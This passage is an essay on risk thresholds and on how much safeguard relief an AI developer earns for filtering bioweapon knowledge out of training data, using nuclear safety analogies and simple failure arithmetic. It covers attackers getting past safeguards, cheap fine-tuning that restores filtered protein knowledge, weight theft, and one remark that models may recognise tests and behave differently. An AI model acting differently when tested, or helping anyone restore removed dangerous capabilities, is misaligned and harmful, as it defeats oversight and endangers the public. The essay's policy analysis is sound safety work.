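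The company could drop the remaining safeguards only if attackers restored the capability in fewer than one attempt in 20,000. The same condition applies to publishing the weights, unless something outside the company's control stops the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, includes controls on the materials for a biological attack, such as reagents, among the layers of defence. If those controls stopped 19 out of 20 attackers, they could replace the company's own safeguards in this example, but the company would then depend on suppliers it does not supervise.

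It is hard to prove that r is small. If testers make n independent attempts and all of them fail, they can be 95 percent confident only that

$$r < \frac{3}{n}$$

approximately. Supporting 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failed attempts, and supporting 1 in 20,000 takes about 60,000. With 300 failed attempts, the company can't rule out the case in which restoration is ten times likelier. The testers also have to be as skilled as the attackers. And attempts in the real world are not independent, because a person who finds a method can publish it, which could take r from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1 overnight.

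An error of 100 times may sound pessimistic, but the gap between Lu's boron dilution estimate and NuScale's figure for core damage was larger.

### When one cause defeats both layers

Multiplying r by s assumes that the inability and the remaining safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people recommend layers of defence without saying how much protection each one adds, and that multiplying the layers' failure rates requires a correction where the layers are not independent.

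A shared weakness can make safeguards far more likely to fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example of several safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. Ten such techniques would all fail together one time in 10 billion if their failures were independent. If a shared weakness defeated all ten one time in 1,000, joint failure would be about ten million times more likely.

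In the company's case, let c be the chance that a single cause defeats both layers in one attempt. Then

$$H \approx N\,(r\,s + c)$$

If c is 1 in 2,000, the total is 0.11 cases a year, or about one every nine years, which is eleven times the company's limit. Improving the remaining safeguards barely helps, because even if they never failed for any other reason, there would still be one case every ten years. To meet the limit, the company would have to get c below 1 in 20,000.

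A shared cause is easy to introduce by accident. A company might use the same classifier to clean the training data and to block dangerous requests. Any dangerous text that the classifier doesn't recognise would then stay in the training data and also get through in conversation. This is a good reason to build the two filters separately, from different examples and preferably by different teams.

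Theft of the weights is another shared cause, because it removes the company's safeguards and lets the thief retrain the model without limit. If the weights leaked once in 50 years and the thief always restored the ability, the leaks alone would produce twice the tolerable rate.

### No agreed limit

The company in the example chose its own tolerable rate, and any real company would have to do the same. AI developers and regulators haven't agreed on a harm threshold comparable to the 1 rem limit in the NRC's zone rule, or on how often such harm could be tolerated. The NRC's rule also doesn't specify how rare an accident must be before a planner can ignore it.

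Other industries do have numerical risk thresholds, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes as limits on estimated risk, defined by likelihood and severity. It cites the UK nuclear industry, where the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds the US aviation limit, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

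Ziosi and colleagues write that AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold indicates what a model could do, but the harm also depends on who wants to use it and what other obstacles they face. Without a stated harm, any particular strength of safeguard is hard to justify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

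Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over the period in which a system is in use, and they want lower limits for worse outcomes. Depending on the limit chosen, the same model with the same evidence could qualify for generous relief or for practically none. If the company in the example keeps the restoration rate of 1 in 1,000 but allows only a 0.1 percent chance of dangerous help each year, its remaining safeguards can fail at most one time in 200 instead of one in 20. If it allows one chance in a million, they can fail at most one time in 200,000.

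Comparing a model with others already in use requires no absolute number. European transport regulators do something similar when they require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI developers choose different baselines, such as human performance, their own previous model or a competitor's. The total risk can then rise without anyone noticing. If each new model were allowed 10 percent more risk than the last, the risk after ten steps would be 2.6 times the original.

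A regulator could start with a rougher limit than 1 rem by naming one harm, setting a tolerable frequency for it and requiring developers to show their estimates of N, r and s. The estimates would be poor at first, but outsiders could see which of the three a company was relying on. NuScale's neighbours cannot always do that, because some of its zone thresholds are proprietary.

### The case for generous relief

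Safeguards have drawbacks even when they work. Suppose that users ask the invented company's model 10 million harmless biology questions a year and that its filter wrongly blocks one in 200. Those errors would frustrate students, nurses and researchers 50,000 times a year. The filter is meant to catch 200 serious attempts, but the designed inability already defeats nearly all of them. Only one attempt in five years restores the ability, so the filter blocks 250,000 harmless questions for each such attempt.

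Vetting also affects people unequally. A professor at a well-known university can easily prove who she is and why she is asking, but a self-taught researcher or a small clinic in a poor country may not be able to. Asking for credentials is hard to justify if the model can't reveal anything dangerous about the subject.

The argument for relief is strongest for open research. Published weights let outsiders study and improve a model without the developer's permission, and O'Brien and colleagues list transparency, research and decentralised access among the benefits. But most downstream safeguards stop working once a model's weights are published. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, call stringent filtering before training the most tamper-resistant safeguard for open models so far. If regulators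 gave developers no credit for filtering, they would discourage the safeguard most likely to last after release.

Relief would also give developers a reason to filter. A company that loses customers by filtering biology out of its training data and still has to run every safeguard has gained nothing. This argument only works if the relief depends on how the developer built the model, because relief based on test scores alone would also go to weak unfiltered models.

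Legitimate users don't have to lose the knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues point out that a developer who confines it to a removable part of the model, as Shilov and colleagues did, can produce one version for the public and another for vetted users. The public version could then have light safeguards while the other kept the full set.

Supporters of relief can also point out that AI safety cases already start from inability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an early case for a widely used system, based on the claim that the system is not capable of serious harm, and breaks this claim into specific capabilities the system must not have. The paper offers the sketch only as an illustration and does not claim that such a case would be sound. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on inability at first, and on control measures once their models become more powerful.

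### The case for little relief

NuScale could describe a stuck valve by its frequency because a reactor does not look for weaknesses in its own safety case. A person who wants a weapon will look for the weakest point and try something else after a failure, so the chance that one attempt succeeds is a poor guide to the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds.

The remaining safeguards are also weaker than the relief in the worked example requires. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7 percent of the time. A company that assumed each of the 200 people in the example had ten attempts would have to use s = 0.5 instead of 0.05. To meet its limit, it would need a model whose missing capability people could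 restore only one time in 10,000. Safeguards may have improved since, and some companies' filters are much better than average, but a developer would have to show this for its own safeguards.

New tools, such as web search, can give a model a capability it lacked without any change to its weights. Clymer and colleagues suggest a developer might argue that advances in such tools will be small, or that it can monitor them and reassess. They also recommend that auditors keep checking a safety case and withdraw certification when new evidence invalidates it. This would bring AI closer to how older industries use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces formal safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965 and describes them as documents that engineers maintain from early development until a system is taken out of service. Relief for a filtered model should therefore lapse whenever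 the developer adds a tool that could supply the missing knowledge.

Retraining looks cheaper than it did a year ago. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, trained protein language models, which learn from protein sequences as other language models learn from text. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and some were trained on data with viral proteins removed. This filtering worked better on larger models and barely affected what they learned about other proteins. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, scaling up improved the filtered models' performance on viral proteins only about a third as much as it did for the unfiltered models.

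The researchers then fine-tuned filtered models on the missing sequences, which restored nearly all the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but even the largest needed only 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, for $47 to $79. They also estimated that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data.

The last condition is central to the disagreement about retraining. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can do 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably do thousands, so computing is not much of an obstacle, but they think good data may be. Their attacks used a set of harmless documents that stands in for dangerous knowledge. Its makers spent more than $200,000 on it and the related tests, thousands of times the price of the computing. Collecting dangerous material could be harder still, though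 O'Brien and colleagues say nobody understands well how the effort relates to the results.

So the right value of r for published weights depends mainly on how scarce the missing data is. For protein sequences, which researchers share in public databases, r could be close to 1 for anyone with the skill. For unpublished laboratory know-how, it could be very low with or without a filter. The filter helps most with material that is public but takes an expert to find and assemble. A developer asking for relief should have to show that the removed subject is of this kind.

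Testing alone can't settle the matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when testers have limited access or resources. It adds that models are increasingly able to recognise a test and may behave differently in one. This is less of a concern when a model lacks knowledge than when it hides its intentions, but a developer that relies on low scores without filtering the training data can't be sure which is the case. Designed inability has an advantage here because it gives the developer a reason to expect low scores.

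The most practical objection is that safeguards serve several purposes. The monitoring that looks for weapons work also catches fraud, stolen accounts and novel jailbreaks, and weight security protects the company's investment as well as the public. A developer that dropped one subject from its monitoring would still pay for the staff, software and alarms, so the saving might be small. NuScale had the same difficulty with its batteries. No safety function needed them, but they also held the emergency valves shut. For most safeguards, the relief a developer could justify is probably a less intrusive version of the same system, which would mainly benefit users whose harmless questions it no longer blocks.
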